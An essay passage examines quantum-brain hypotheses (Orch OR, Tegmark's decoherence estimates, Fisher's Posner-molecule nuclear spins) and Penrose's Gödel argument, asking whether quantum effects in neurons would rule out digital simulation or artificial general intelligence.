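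Hameroff (2012), in *How quantum brain biology can rescue conscious free will*, suggests that people have about 40 conscious moments a second, to match a rhythm in the brain's electrical activity. Each would take 25 milliseconds, which requires

$$E_G \approx \frac{1.05 \times 10^{-34}\ \text{J s}}{0.025\ \text{s}} \approx 4 \times 10^{-33}\ \text{J}$$

This is about a trillionth of the thermal energy of a typical molecule at body temperature. $E_G$ only determines when the collapse happens and doesn't have to move any molecules, so the comparison doesn't refute the theory. But it gives an idea of how much isolation the theory needs. If the tubulins become entangled with the water around them, any displaced mass in the water also counts towards $E_G$, and the collapse comes sooner. Hameroff and Penrose accept that its outcome would then be effectively random. This would hide the non-computable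 influence that Penrose expects the collapse to have because of his argument about mathematical proof.

The state would also have to be large. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, calculated that a billion tubulins in superposition would collapse after about 500 milliseconds. If $E_G$ grows in proportion to the number of tubulins, a 25-millisecond event would need about 20 billion of them. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that a neuron contains about a billion tubulins, so if a tenth of them took part, the state would have to extend across about 200 neurons.

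### Tegmark's calculation

Decoherence happens when information about an object's state leaks into its surroundings. Suppose a tiny grain floating in water is in a superposition of two places a centimetre apart. The first water molecule to hit it rebounds in a way that depends on where the grain was, so the molecule now carries a record of the grain's position. For practical purposes, the two possibilities can no longer interfere. The collision barely changes the grain's motion, so an object can lose coherence long before it loses any noticeable energy. The physicist Max Tegmark suspected that people who expected large quantum states in the brain had overlooked this difference.

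Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, first modelled a neuron in a superposition of firing and resting. When a neuron fires, sodium ions rush in through its membrane. Using typical dimensions for an axon, the long fibre that carries a neuron's output, he estimated that about a million ions would have to be both inside and outside a membrane 8 nanometres thick. A collision with any one of them is enough to reveal whether the neuron has fired, so the coherence lasts for roughly

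$$\tau \sim \frac{1}{N n \sigma v}$$

where $N$ is the number of ions in superposition, $n$ is the density of particles that could hit them, $\sigma$ is the size of the target each ion presents, and $v$ is the speed of the particles. Collisions with other ions or with water give about $10^{-20}$ seconds. Even without a collision, the electric force from nearby ions would destroy the superposition in about $10^{-19}$ seconds.

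He then turned to microtubules. In a model that other physicists had proposed, a kink travels along the microtubule, with dipoles pointing one way in front of it and the other way behind. Tegmark imagined a kink in two places at once and calculated how quickly the nearest ion outside the microtubule would be affected by which place it was in. His formula is approximately

$$\tau \sim \frac{4\pi\epsilon_0\, a^3 \sqrt{mkT}}{N q^2 s}$$

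The ion has mass $m$ and is a distance $a$ from the kink, whose two positions are a distance $s$ apart. The kink carries a charge of about $N = 1{,}000$ electrons, each with charge $q$. The temperature is $T$, and $\epsilon_0$ and $k$ are constants of nature. The result is about $10^{-13}$ seconds.

Tegmark took the relevant brain processes to last between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-1}$ seconds, at least ten billion times longer than either superposition. The kink needs about $5 \times 10^{-7}$ seconds to travel along a short microtubule, so it would lose its coherence almost as soon as it started moving. These estimates are rough, but the gap is so wide that even large errors would not close it. If a single ion crossed the membrane instead of a million, the neuron's superposition would still last only about $10^{-14}$ seconds.

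Tegmark concluded that the brain processes related to cognition are classical, and that there is nothing fundamentally wrong with ignoring quantum coherence in ordinary neural network simulations. He also argued that even an undiscovered, long-lived quantum process couldn't make consciousness quantum, because it would lose its coherence as soon as it communicated with neurons. That may be right about consciousness, but it doesn't rule out quantum computation in the brain, because a quantum computer also loses its coherence when it delivers an answer, and the answer is still useful.

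### The reply from Orch OR's defenders

Hagan and colleagues agreed that neurons are unlikely to be in superpositions of firing and resting, but Orch OR doesn't require them to be. They also objected that Tegmark's microtubule calculation was for a kink in two places at once, while Orch OR at the time involved tubulins in a superposition of two slightly different shapes.

Hagan and colleagues made three main changes to the calculation. The most important was to the separation $s$. Tegmark had used 24 nanometres, the width of a microtubule, but in Orch OR the atomic nuclei in a tubulin have to move only about their own diameter, which is about seven orders of magnitude less. A smaller separation gives the surroundings less information. They also replaced the kink's charge with tubulin's dipole, because ions of the opposite charge gather around a protein and cancel most of its charge at a distance.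 Finally, they accounted for water weakening electric forces. Together, the changes raised the coherence time to between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$ seconds.

They also objected that Tegmark's formula implies coherence should disappear faster at lower temperatures, whereas many quantum devices work only when they are extremely cold. But their revised formula depends on temperature in the same way, as they acknowledge, so the objection applies to their own estimate too. The formula also assumes that coherence disappears before the system has time to change by itself, and they point out that this no longer holds if coherence lasts as long as $10^{-5}$ seconds. These are fair reasons to distrust the formula, but they leave us without a reliable estimate.

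The number of tubulins may be a more serious problem. Tegmark divided by the number of charges in superposition, because a disturbance to any one of them was enough to destroy it. Hagan and colleagues used the dipole of a single tubulin, yet Orch OR requires billions of tubulins to share one state. If disturbing any of them would destroy that state, dividing $10^{-4}$ seconds by a billion gives $10^{-13}$ seconds, which is Tegmark's figure. Some entangled states withstand disturbance better than this rough argument assumes, but anyone who relies on the longer time needs to explain why sharing the state among so many tubulins wouldn't shorten it.

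Even $10^{-4}$ seconds is 250 times too short for a 25-millisecond event. Hagan and colleagues proposed that the cell shields its microtubules. Water molecules near a microtubule may line up, and a gel of the protein actin may surround bundles of microtubules and keep disturbances further away. They calculated that this would extend coherence to between $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-1}$ seconds. The gel would then turn back into liquid to let signals in and out. They also suggested that the cell's energy supply could maintain coherence, as a laser's does at room temperature. Lasers show that warmth doesn't always destroy coherence, but the light waves in a laser don't need to be entangled with each other, as the units of a quantum computer do.

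The two sides still disagree about whether this shielding exists. Mavromatos (2010), in *Quantum Mechanical Aspects of Cell Microtubules*, is informative because he has spent years developing a quantum model of microtubules and thinks Tegmark's estimate is probably misleading. In his model, the water inside a microtubule provides some isolation, but coherence still lasts for at most $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ seconds. He considers this long enough to help a microtubule carry energy efficiently but much too short for conscious perception. He adds that Penrose and Hameroff assumed sufficient isolation without proving it.

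| System | Estimated coherence time (seconds) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron both firing and resting | $10^{-20}$ to $10^{-19}$ | Tegmark |
| Kink in two places on a microtubule | $10^{-13}$ | Tegmark |
| Dipoles in a microtubule filled with ordered water | At most $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | Mavromatos |
| Tubulin with nuclei slightly displaced | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | Hagan and colleagues |
| The same, with shielding by actin gel | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | Hagan and colleagues |
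| Needed for 40 conscious moments a second | $2.5 \times 10^{-2}$ | Hameroff |

Estimates of coherence time span 19 orders of magnitude, but much of the spread comes from people calculating the coherence of different things. Only the estimate that adds the proposed shielding reaches the time that Orch OR needs.

### What would store the information?

Calculating a coherence time requires knowing what is supposed to stay coherent. In a quantum computer, it is the basic unit, the qubit, which needs two distinct states. The chemist Jeffrey Reimers and several colleagues think Orch OR has never had a workable qubit.

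They had tested an earlier version of the theory in 2009. In that version, tubulin switched between two shapes, and Fröhlich condensation kept the switching coherent. Herbert Fröhlich had predicted that if many vibrating molecules received enough energy, much of it would collect in a single shared vibration. Reimers, McKemmish and colleagues (2013) summarise the results in *The revised Penrose–Hameroff orchestrated objective-reduction proposal for human consciousness*. The change of shape was an irreversible chemical reaction, not a vibration that could go back and forth. A Fröhlich condensate would be extremely incoherent, and even its non-quantum effects would be significant only if parts of the system were hotter than 500 kelvin (about 227°C) while the rest was at room temperature.

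In their 2014 review, Hameroff and Penrose switch from changes of shape to tubulin's dipoles. The candidates include electric dipoles from London forces, magnetic dipoles and nuclear spins. A London force is a weak attraction that arises when the electrons in one molecule shift briefly and cause a matching shift in a neighbour. Reimers and colleagues object that these shifts are fluctuations, and that nobody has explained how they could produce two stable states. Hameroff and Penrose don't explain in the review how the magnetic states would form, or name the nuclei that would provide the spins.

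They think a serious version of Orch OR would have to specify the qubit's states, explain how qubits become entangled and how the cell reads them, and show how coherence lasts long enough. Maintaining coherence would be difficult for any qubit that interacts even slightly with moving electrons. Coherence in observed processes of that kind usually lasts between 10 femtoseconds and 30 picoseconds ($10^{-14}$ to $3 \times 10^{-11}$ seconds). A 25-millisecond event is nearly a billion times longer than the top of that range.

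This criticism doesn't rule out a suitable qubit, and a theory can reasonably change when a test goes against it. But the early version made a definite claim that chemists could check, while its replacement offers several possibilities in too little detail to test any of them.

### Fisher's nuclear spins

In *Quantum Cognition*, Fisher (2015) worked in the opposite direction, first asking what in the brain could stay coherent for long enough and then looking for a way that neurons might use it. He settled on atomic nuclei, which are much better insulated from their surroundings than electrons are. Many nuclei have spin, which makes them behave like tiny magnets.

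Most elements common in living things are unsuitable. A nucleus with a spin greater than one half also responds to electric fields, which are strong and constantly changing in water. A nucleus with no spin can't store anything in this way. That leaves only hydrogen and phosphorus, and Fisher chose phosphorus. Cells use it all the time as phosphate, a phosphorus atom surrounded by four oxygen atoms.

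In an ordinary phosphate ion, the phosphorus spin stays coherent for only about a second, because a hydrogen nucleus binds to the ion and disturbs the spin. Fisher therefore needed a structure that would protect the spin better. Experiments with artificial body fluid had found evidence of a cluster called a Posner molecule, made of nine calcium ions and six phosphates, and he inferred that it is probably also present in real body fluids. Nearly all calcium and oxygen nuclei have no spin, so they do little to disturb the phosphorus spins inside the cluster.

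The surrounding water still contains hydrogen nuclei. Their magnetic fields would make the phosphorus spins turn at a rate of about $f_{\text{dip}} = 10^3$ times a second, which suggests that coherence would last a millisecond. But the Posner molecule tumbles in the water about $f_{\text{rot}} = 10^{11}$ times a second, so the disturbances keep changing direction and nearly cancel out. Fisher estimated that coherence would last for

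$$t \approx \frac{f_{\text{rot}}}{f_{\text{dip}}^2} = \frac{10^{11}}{(10^3)^2} = 10^5\ \text{seconds}$$

or about a day. He later raised this to 21 days or more.

The spins also have to become entangled. Cells often produce pyrophosphate, which is two phosphates joined together. To split it, an enzyme first has to stop it rotating and turn it into the right position. In Fisher's simplified model, the pyrophosphate can turn only if its two phosphorus spins are in a singlet state, a form of entanglement in which they always point in opposite directions. In the other possible states, the quantum paths for turning clockwise and anticlockwise cancel out. So the enzyme mostly releases phosphates whose spins are entangled.

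If the two phosphates end up in different Posner molecules, those molecules are entangled too. Neurons might then absorb them along with other material from outside the cell. When two Posner molecules meet inside a neuron, their spin states affect whether they can bind. A bound pair no longer tumbles and probably dissolves more easily, which releases calcium. Since calcium triggers the release of neurotransmitters, the binding makes the next neuron more likely to fire. If each molecule in the pair has an entangled partner in a second neuron, whether the pair binds will be correlated with whether their partners bind.

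*Spin quantum computing, spin quantum cognition* (2025) compares this final stage to reading a quantum computer. In the Kane design, which also stores information in nuclear spins, a nearby electron reveals the state of each nucleus. In Fisher's proposal, the binding of two molecules does this. The comparison shows that Fisher has offered answers to questions that Reimers and colleagues said Orch OR left open: what the qubit is, how it becomes entangled and how the cell reads it.

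It is less clear what the brain would gain. Entanglement can correlate events in distant neurons, but it can't carry a message between them, so the correlations would help only if the brain usefully combined them with ordinary signals. *Quantum information in the Posner model of quantum cognition* (2017) works out which computations the spins could perform if Fisher is right. To simplify the problem, it sometimes assumes complete control over individual atoms and molecules, which a neuron doesn't have. *Can biological quantum networks solve NP-hard problems?* (2019) notes that Fisher counts any influence on how readily neurons fire as "quantum cognition". It argues that the spins might alter the rates of some reactions in an otherwise classical network, but that this would hardly be quantum computing.

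### How long would the spins stay entangled?

Chemists normally find that phosphorus spins in small dissolved molecules relax within a few seconds, so Fisher's estimates surprised Thomas Player and Peter Hore at Oxford. In *Posner qubits* (2018), they simulated two Posner molecules, each with six phosphorus nuclei. The simulation started with a nucleus in one molecule entangled with a nucleus in the other in a singlet state, and the remaining ten nuclei in random states.

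They found that two things happen to the entanglement. First, it spreads from the original pair to neighbouring nuclei, because the nuclei in each molecule influence each other through their shared electrons. Within a second, the probability of finding the original pair in the singlet state falls to a quarter, the value expected from chance alone. It occasionally rises again, but most of the time no two nuclei are entangled with each other. Entanglement among more than two nuclei may still exist, but it isn't obvious whether Fisher's mechanism could use it.

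The other is decoherence. Fisher had considered the magnetic fields of hydrogen nuclei in the water, but Player and Hore showed that the phosphorus nuclei inside the molecule disturb each other much more. As the molecule tumbles, the fields from its own nuclei keep changing. The rate at which this destroys the singlet state is

$$\Gamma_S = 7.86 \times 10^{-6} \times \tau_c \ \text{per second}$$

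where $\tau_c$ is the time in picoseconds that the molecule typically takes to change its orientation. In pure water at body temperature, $\tau_c$ is about 58 picoseconds, so the entanglement lasts for about 2,200 seconds, or 37 minutes.

Player and Hore regard this as an upper limit. Slower tumbling makes the entanglement disappear faster, and a Posner molecule in the brain could easily be slowed by sticking to a protein or a membrane. Dissolved oxygen is magnetic and would also disturb the spins. Posner molecules might swap phosphates with the surrounding fluid, which would replace an entangled nucleus with a random one. They might also switch between different structures, which could destroy the singlet state within seconds.

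This is a weaker objection than Tegmark's to superpositions of neurons. The limit of 37 minutes is about a fortieth of Fisher's original day, but it is still much longer than a thought. Within that time, however, the entangled phosphates have to form Posner molecules outside the cells, enter separate neurons and meet suitable partners there. Whether they could do all this in minutes or seconds depends on chemistry that nobody has measured in a brain.

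Later work casts more doubt on the Posner molecule. *The Biological Qubit* (2022) examines versions that lack the symmetry Fisher assumed, in which the molecule looks the same after a third of a turn. It suggests that a smaller cluster, the calcium phosphate dimer, is a better candidate because it could preserve entangled spins for hundreds of seconds. That would support the idea of long-lived spins in calcium phosphate, but perhaps not the rest of Fisher's proposal, because his explanation of how spins control binding depends on the Posner molecule's symmetry. Without that symmetry, the spins may survive but have no way to affect the neuron.

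### What the experiments can show

A quantum effect in a living cell may have nothing to do with thinking. For example, Mavromatos describes experiments at about 21°C on light-gathering proteins from marine algae, in which electrons appeared to stay coherent for 400 femtoseconds across about 2 nanometres. This may help the algae move energy to where they need it. Hameroff and Penrose reasonably cite photosynthesis as evidence that life can use quantum coherence in warm conditions, but a 25-millisecond event would last about 60 billion times longer than the coherence reported in the algae.

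Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group in Japan did work closer to Orch OR, applying alternating current to individual microtubules. According to Hameroff and Penrose, the microtubules conducted much better at certain frequencies, such as 8.9 megahertz, and longer ones conducted better than shorter ones. Hameroff and Penrose consider this clear evidence of coherent quantum states at brain temperature. Reimers and colleagues reply that without a defined qubit, nothing connects these measurements to the theory. It would also take other experiments to show that neurons use these electrical properties.

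The same is true of research from 2024 on superradiance in tryptophan, an amino acid in tubulin and many other proteins. Superradiance is a collective quantum effect in which a group of molecules emits light faster and more intensely than the molecules would separately. For it to matter to thinking, neurons would have to produce the light in useful amounts and change their behaviour in response.

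Physicists can also test gravity-related collapse without involving the brain. In some models, the collapse constantly jostles charged particles, which should make ordinary matter give off faint radiation. Physicists can look for this radiation with underground detectors, where the rock above blocks most cosmic rays. If they find less than a model predicts, that model is wrong, at least with the settings it assumes. But the formula $\tau \approx \hbar/E_G$ gives only an average time before collapse and doesn't predict radiation, so this result wouldn't rule out a version in which the collapse emits nothing. Hameroff and Penrose suggest testing collapse more directly by holding a crystal a hundredth of a millimetre wide in a superposition of two positions, about the width of an atomic nucleus apart, for seconds or minutes. Confirming that gravity causes collapse would support Orch OR, but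 it wouldn't show whether anything in a microtubule stays isolated for long enough.

Other experiments use anaesthesia to study consciousness. In 2018 researchers compared the effects of different isotopes of xenon, an anaesthetic gas, on mice. The isotopes are almost identical chemically, but only some have nuclear spin. A difference in anaesthetic strength would suggest that spin matters, if the researchers could rule out mass and purity as causes, but it wouldn't show where in the brain the spin acts. In 2024 another group gave rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, to see whether it changed their response to an anaesthetic. Even a large effect could have an ordinary explanation, because microtubules help carry material to synapses. Both experiments concern how easily an animal loses consciousness, which reveals little about how well it can think.

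Brain scans are even harder to interpret. In 2022, Kerskens and López Pérez reported MRI signals that they thought might point to non-classical processes in the human brain. MRI detects the spins of hydrogen nuclei, mostly in water, so it can't show a neuron computing with entangled states. Their argument is therefore indirect and depends on ruling out ordinary influences on the signal, such as blood moving with each heartbeat.

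Supporters and critics of Orch OR disagree about how strongly this evidence supports it. *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*, a recent review, finds no empirical support for long-lived coherence in microtubules at body temperature and says that nobody has demonstrated quantum processing by microtubules in a living organism. It describes isotope effects in anaesthesia as a testable idea that is still conceptual. *Quantum theories of consciousness* criticizes much of the recent discussion for using quantum terms without giving a mechanism. Even *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction*, which tries to strengthen Orch OR, accepts that the entanglement of microtubules across neurons remains unproven.

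*A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* is more favourable to the hypothesis that consciousness depends on quantum collapse, but it treats Penrose's claim that human understanding is non-computable as a separate matter. Someone could therefore accept its interpretation of the experiments and still believe that a digital computer can match human performance.

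An experiment would bear directly on AGI only if it measured learning, memory or problem-solving. In *Quantum Brain?*, Mershin, Nanopoulos and Skoulakis planned such an experiment with fruit flies. They proposed that the brain stores memories as a pattern of proteins attached to its microtubules, and predicted that learning would rearrange one of these proteins, MAP-2. But ordinary chemistry could rearrange it too, so the prediction doesn't distinguish a quantum brain from a classical one. Mavromatos describes fruit-fly experiments as consistent with his microtubule model, but not as conclusive evidence of quantum effects in the brain.

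Researchers could test Fisher's proposal more sharply with lithium, which affects mood and is a common treatment for bipolar disorder. Its two stable isotopes have different nuclear spins, and Fisher estimates that in water lithium-6 stays coherent for up to five minutes and lithium-7 for only about ten seconds. *Entanglement and coherence in pure and doped Posner molecules* (2023) models what would happen if lithium entered Posner molecules, where its spin would disturb the phosphorus spins by an amount that depends on the isotope. Researchers could give one group of animals lithium-6 and another an equal dose of lithium-7, then compare how well they learn. They would have to check that both isotopes reached the same parts of the brain, because lithium-7 is about a sixth heavier and may move through cells a little more slowly. If the groups still performed differently, nuclear spin would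 be a serious candidate for the cause. But the effect might still be only a change in the rate of a chemical reaction, which engineers could include in an ordinary simulation by adjusting a number.

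## Would quantum effects in neurons rule out machine intelligence?

If experiments show that neurons rely on quantum effects, the implications for AGI will depend on what those effects do. They might only determine how the brain's molecules behave, they might carry out a quantum computation, or, as Penrose believes, they might do something that no computation can reproduce. Since AGI is judged by performance, quantum effects would be an obstacle to it only if they let brains produce outputs that a machine can't produce, or can't produce in a reasonable time.

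### If quantum physics only sets the chemistry

A neuron's membrane contains channels, proteins that let particular ions through. Quantum mechanics determines the shape of each channel and how strongly it attracts ions, which is why potassium passes through a potassium channel far more easily than sodium does. But the rest of the neuron responds to the resulting current and voltage. Someone who has measured how the current varies with voltage can predict the neuron's behaviour without calculating what any electron is doing.

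The Hodgkin–Huxley model shows how this works. Its main equation is

$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = I - g_{Na}\,m^3h\,(V-E_{Na}) - g_K\,n^4\,(V-E_K) - g_L\,(V-E_L)$$

Here $V$ is the voltage across the membrane, $C$ is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and $I$ is the incoming current. The other terms are the currents through the sodium channels, the potassium channels and a small leak. The $g$s measure how easily current flows when the channels are fully open, and the $E$s are the voltages at which each current stops. The variables $m$, $h$ and $n$ lie between 0 and 1 and track how far the channels have opened. Quantum mechanics helps determine the constants, but Planck's constant doesn't appear in the equation. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley got the constants' values in 1952 by measuring a squid's nerve fibre, long before anyone knew the channels' structure.

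The same reasoning applies to less familiar quantum effects. In some enzymes, hydrogen nuclei tunnel through an energy barrier they lack the energy to climb over, which speeds up the reaction. A model of the cell has to include the faster rate but not the tunnelling itself.

Quantum events could also make a neuron's firing slightly random. A simulation can imitate this by drawing random numbers with the right probabilities. The simulation won't reproduce exactly what a particular brain does next, but the brain itself might not do the same thing twice under the same conditions.

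Quantum effects in neurons would matter more to someone who wanted to copy a particular person. In *Can computers become conscious?*, a 2016 talk replying to Penrose, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics rules out a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. If a person's identity depended on such states, nobody could copy that person and keep the original. Aaronson thinks it is an open question whether people are copyable in this sense. But an AGI only has to perform as well as people do, so it needn't be a copy of anyone.

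### If neurons perform quantum computation

A quantum computation is harder to simulate because the model has to represent the quantum states themselves. Three ordinary bits are always in one of eight arrangements, from 000 to 111, but three qubits can be in a superposition of all eight. A full description gives each arrangement an amplitude, a complex number that determines how likely the arrangement is to appear and how it interferes with the others. Every extra qubit doubles the number of amplitudes, so $n$ qubits need $2^n$. Programs commonly use 16 bytes to store each amplitude.

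| Qubits | Amplitudes | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|
| 12, as in two of Fisher's Posner molecules | 4,096 | 66 kilobytes |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 17 gigabytes |
| 50 | $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ | 18 petabytes (18 million gigabytes) |
| 100 | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | $2 \times 10^{31}$ bytes |

A good laptop can simulate 30 qubits by storing every amplitude, while 50 would strain the largest supercomputers. For a state shared by 20 billion tubulins, roughly what Orch OR seems to need for a 25-millisecond event, the number of amplitudes would be about six billion digits long.

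With a large but finite amount of memory and time, an ordinary computer could still update every amplitude at each step and get the same probabilities as the quantum computer. It could save memory by recalculating amplitudes instead of storing them, though this would take much longer. A quantum computer can therefore be much faster than a digital one, but it can't solve any problem that a digital computer couldn't eventually solve. So if neurons perform quantum computation in the standard sense, this would imply that human thought takes a lot of memory or time to simulate, but not that it is non-computable.

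Simulating quantum effects in neurons on a classical computer might not take much computing power. The computation needed grows exponentially with the size of the system under the general method, but there are shortcuts for many special cases, such as systems in which only a few units are strongly entangled. Decoherence also tends to make quantum systems easier to simulate. Computer scientists suspect that no shortcut works for every quantum computation, but nobody has proved it.

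To match the brain's performance, engineers could look for a classical method that does the same job instead of simulating the brain's quantum states. This would fail only if people's abilities depended on a quantum speed-up that no classical method could match, and the known speed-ups don't look much like human abilities. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that factorises large numbers exponentially faster than any known classical method. Quantum computers should also be very good at simulating molecules, and people are bad at both tasks. Aaronson adds that there is no evidence that brains can efficiently solve NP-hard problems, which include difficult kinds of scheduling and route planning. Most computer scientists doubt that quantum computers can do that either.

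A better candidate is Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm for searching through possibilities, since people often seem to search for a memory, a word or a plan. To find one item among $N$ in no particular order, a classical computer has to check about $N/2$ on average, whereas Grover's algorithm takes about

$$\frac{\pi}{4}\sqrt{N}$$

steps. For a million items, that is about 785 steps instead of 500,000.

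Even so, a brain might not gain much, because neurons are slow. If a brain took one quantum search step every thousandth of a second and a single processor checked a billion items a second, the processor would be faster for searches of up to about 2.5 trillion items. At that size, both would need about 20 minutes. The brain would be faster only on longer searches, and its quantum state would have to stay coherent throughout. A brain running many searches at once would do better, but so would a computer with many processors.

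There may be useful quantum algorithms that nobody has discovered, perhaps for learning. But some apparent quantum advantages have already disappeared. A quantum algorithm for recommending products had looked exponentially faster than any classical one, until Ewin Tang found a classical algorithm in 2018 that removed the exponential advantage.

If the brain did rely on an irreplaceable speed-up, engineers could try to build a quantum computer with the same speed-up. A quantum computer can represent each two-state unit of a quantum system with roughly one reliable qubit, so the computing resources required needn't grow exponentially with the system's size. Reliable qubits are hard to make. Google's Willow chip, introduced in December 2024, has 105 qubits. Google used nearly all of them to store one error-corrected qubit, which lasted more than twice as long as the best single qubit on the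 chip. Quantinuum introduced a 98-qubit machine called Helios in November 2025 and reported that it could encode 48 error-corrected qubits. IBM has said it aims to deliver a machine with 200 error-corrected qubits in 2029. A tenfold improvement during 2026 would still leave such machines tens of millions of times too small to represent 20 billion tubulins.

If the brain relied on large quantum computations, a digital computer might be too slow to match it, and a sufficiently large quantum computer might be decades away. But the brain would also show that such computations can work at body temperature on about 20 watts, whereas Google has to cool its Willow quantum chip to nearly absolute zero. Engineers who discovered how neurons work without such cooling would probably build much better quantum computers, and might even reach AGI sooner.

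### Can a computer simulate any physical system?

If the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle is true, some kind of computer could perfectly simulate neurons, including any quantum effects in them. The original Church–Turing thesis, from the 1930s, was about which calculations a person could do by following rules. In 1985, the physicist David Deutsch turned it into a claim about which physical processes a computer could simulate.

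He argued that quantum theory is compatible with his principle if the universal machine is a quantum computer. An ordinary digital computer can't perfectly simulate a quantity that varies continuously, so people often use a weaker version of the principle. In Aaronson's version, a Turing machine, an idealised digital computer with unlimited memory, can simulate the laws of physics to any desired precision, perhaps with the help of random numbers.

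Both versions are conjectures that can't be proved from the known laws of physics, because they also cover undiscovered laws. Aaronson accepts his version because he sees no compelling reason to think that any physical process can solve uncomputable problems. That is a sensible default, but it can't settle the argument with Penrose, who claims that an undiscovered law allows such a process. Penrose (1996), answering nine commentaries on his book *Shadows of the Mind*, complained that his critics presume there must be a flaw in his argument.

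Mathematics alone doesn't guarantee that the principle is true. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, cite work by Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showing that some differential equations have solutions that a digital computer can't compute. It isn't yet known whether brains use anything like this.

The principle doesn't guarantee that a simulation will be fast. As Landgrebe and Smith object, it also doesn't provide a way to obtain the description of a brain that the simulation would start from.

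Chalmers's argument for E2 requires something close to the weaker version, because it rests on the claim that simulations can follow microphysical processes as closely as one likes. According to Awret's *Introduction* (2012) to the commentaries on Chalmers, Arkady Plotnitsky denies that microphysical processes can be simulated this closely, and concludes that neither the emulation argument nor the evolutionary argument gives convincing grounds for expecting AGI soon.

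In defending the emulation argument against Plotnitsky, Chalmers focused on the brain's complexity. He thought it more than likely that by the end of this century people would be able to simulate individual cells, their connections and their plasticity very well. He allowed another century for any remaining structure inside neurons and in the brain as a whole, and a third century for the body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates" but thought them reasonable.

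This is a good answer if the problem is that brains are complicated, because people can make progress on complicated things, but three centuries of work wouldn't remove a limit in principle. E2 could still hold despite such a limit, because an emulation only has to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. The limit would matter only if intelligent behaviour depended on whatever the simulation left out, as Penrose argues it does.

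### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a theorem about formal systems, which consist of fixed axioms and rules that a computer could apply. If such a system is consistent and can do basic arithmetic, it cannot prove some true statements about numbers, nor can it prove its own consistency. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that minds are not machines, because people can see truths of this kind that a machine can't. Penrose developed the argument in two books.

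He often states it in terms of programs that never stop. Imagine a program that checks the even numbers after 2 in turn and stops if it finds one that isn't the sum of two prime numbers. Mathematicians believe that it would run forever, but nobody has proved it. Penrose thinks that human understanding of such questions goes beyond any program, and his reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. List all the programs that take a whole number as their input, and call them $C_0, C_1, C_2$ and so on. $C_q(n)$ is what happens when program $q$ runs on the number $n$.
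2. Suppose that a single program, $A$, captures all the methods people have for showing that a program never stops. Given $q$ and $n$, $A$ stops only when it has established that $C_q(n)$ runs forever. Suppose also that $A$ is sound, meaning that it never establishes anything false.
3. Now give $A$ the same number twice. $A(n,n)$ depends on only one number, so it must be somewhere in the list. Say that it is program $k$, so $A(n,n) = C_k(n)$.
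4. Let $n$ be $k$ itself. Then $A(k,k) = C_k(k)$.
5. If this computation stopped, $A$ would have established that $C_k(k)$ runs forever. But $C_k(k)$ is the same computation, which has just stopped, so $A$ would be wrong. Since $A$ is sound, $C_k(k)$ must run forever.
6. $A$ can never establish this, because $A(k,k)$ runs forever too. Yet we have just established it. So $A$ doesn't capture all our methods after all.
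7. The same reasoning works for any program, so no program captures human mathematical understanding.

The mathematics in steps 3 to 5 is correct, but there is a problem in step 6. We have shown only that $C_k(k)$ runs forever *if $A$ is sound*, and a program could work that out too. To conclude that $C_k(k)$ runs forever without that condition, a person has to know that $A$ is sound.

In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) considers what would follow if a sound formal system captured human reasoning. The system could prove that if it is consistent, then its Gödel sentence (a true statement that it can't prove) is true, but it couldn't prove that it is consistent. People would therefore be unable to see that the system behind their own reasoning was consistent, which Chalmers finds unsurprising because the system could be as complicated as the brain.

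Penrose concludes only that human mathematicians don't use a *knowably* sound algorithm to find out what is true. He notes that none of the nine commentators disputed this. But mathematicians could still be using an unsound algorithm, or a sound one that no one can know is sound, and his critics have defended both possibilities.

### Could human reasoning be inconsistent?

The simplest reply is that people make mistakes, so there is no reason to demand that a machine be infallible. Alan Turing had already made this reply in his 1950 paper on machine intelligence. Aaronson says he judges whether axioms are consistent by trial and error. He is very confident that the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent, and the usual axioms of set theory seem consistent to him too, but he has no idea once someone adds an axiom about a certain enormous kind of infinity. Gödel's theorem doesn't stop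 a program from working the same way.

Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct their errors. He is interested in what they could establish in principle, given enough time and care. He thinks their ability to recognise mistakes shows they have access to an ideal standard of proof. He also warns that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, the science that depends on it would collapse.

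The warning seems exaggerated. Engineers can rely on arithmetic without proof that every method a mathematician might use is consistent. Chalmers does grant Penrose, for the sake of argument, that people have a sound underlying competence, partly because he doubts that their ability to see mathematical truths comes from being unsound.

A larger problem with using Penrose's reply against AGI is that his argument is about an idealised mathematician, but an AGI has to match actual people, who get tired and eventually die. Penrose admits that it may seem reasonable to suppose that real mathematicians are computational even though the ideal they strive for isn't. He then asks how a computational being could come close to that ideal. It might do so by guessing, checking its guesses and learning from others, which is also how mathematicians seem to do it.

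The philosopher Tim Maudlin made the related point that everything a person says and does in a lifetime is a finite amount of output, so some program could produce it. Penrose objects that a program with a stored answer for every possible conversation would be absurdly large, and that whoever wrote the answers would need to understand the questions. He is right that nobody could build an AGI that way. But a stored list is only one kind of program, and his objection doesn't show that every program able to converse competently would have to be so large.

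### Could people know that their own reasoning is sound?

The other reply is that human reasoning may be sound, but people can't verify that it is. Sarma (2006), in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, quotes Daryl McCullough, one of the nine commentators, as concluding that Penrose had found a limit on people's ability to reason about their own reasoning, not an advantage over computers.

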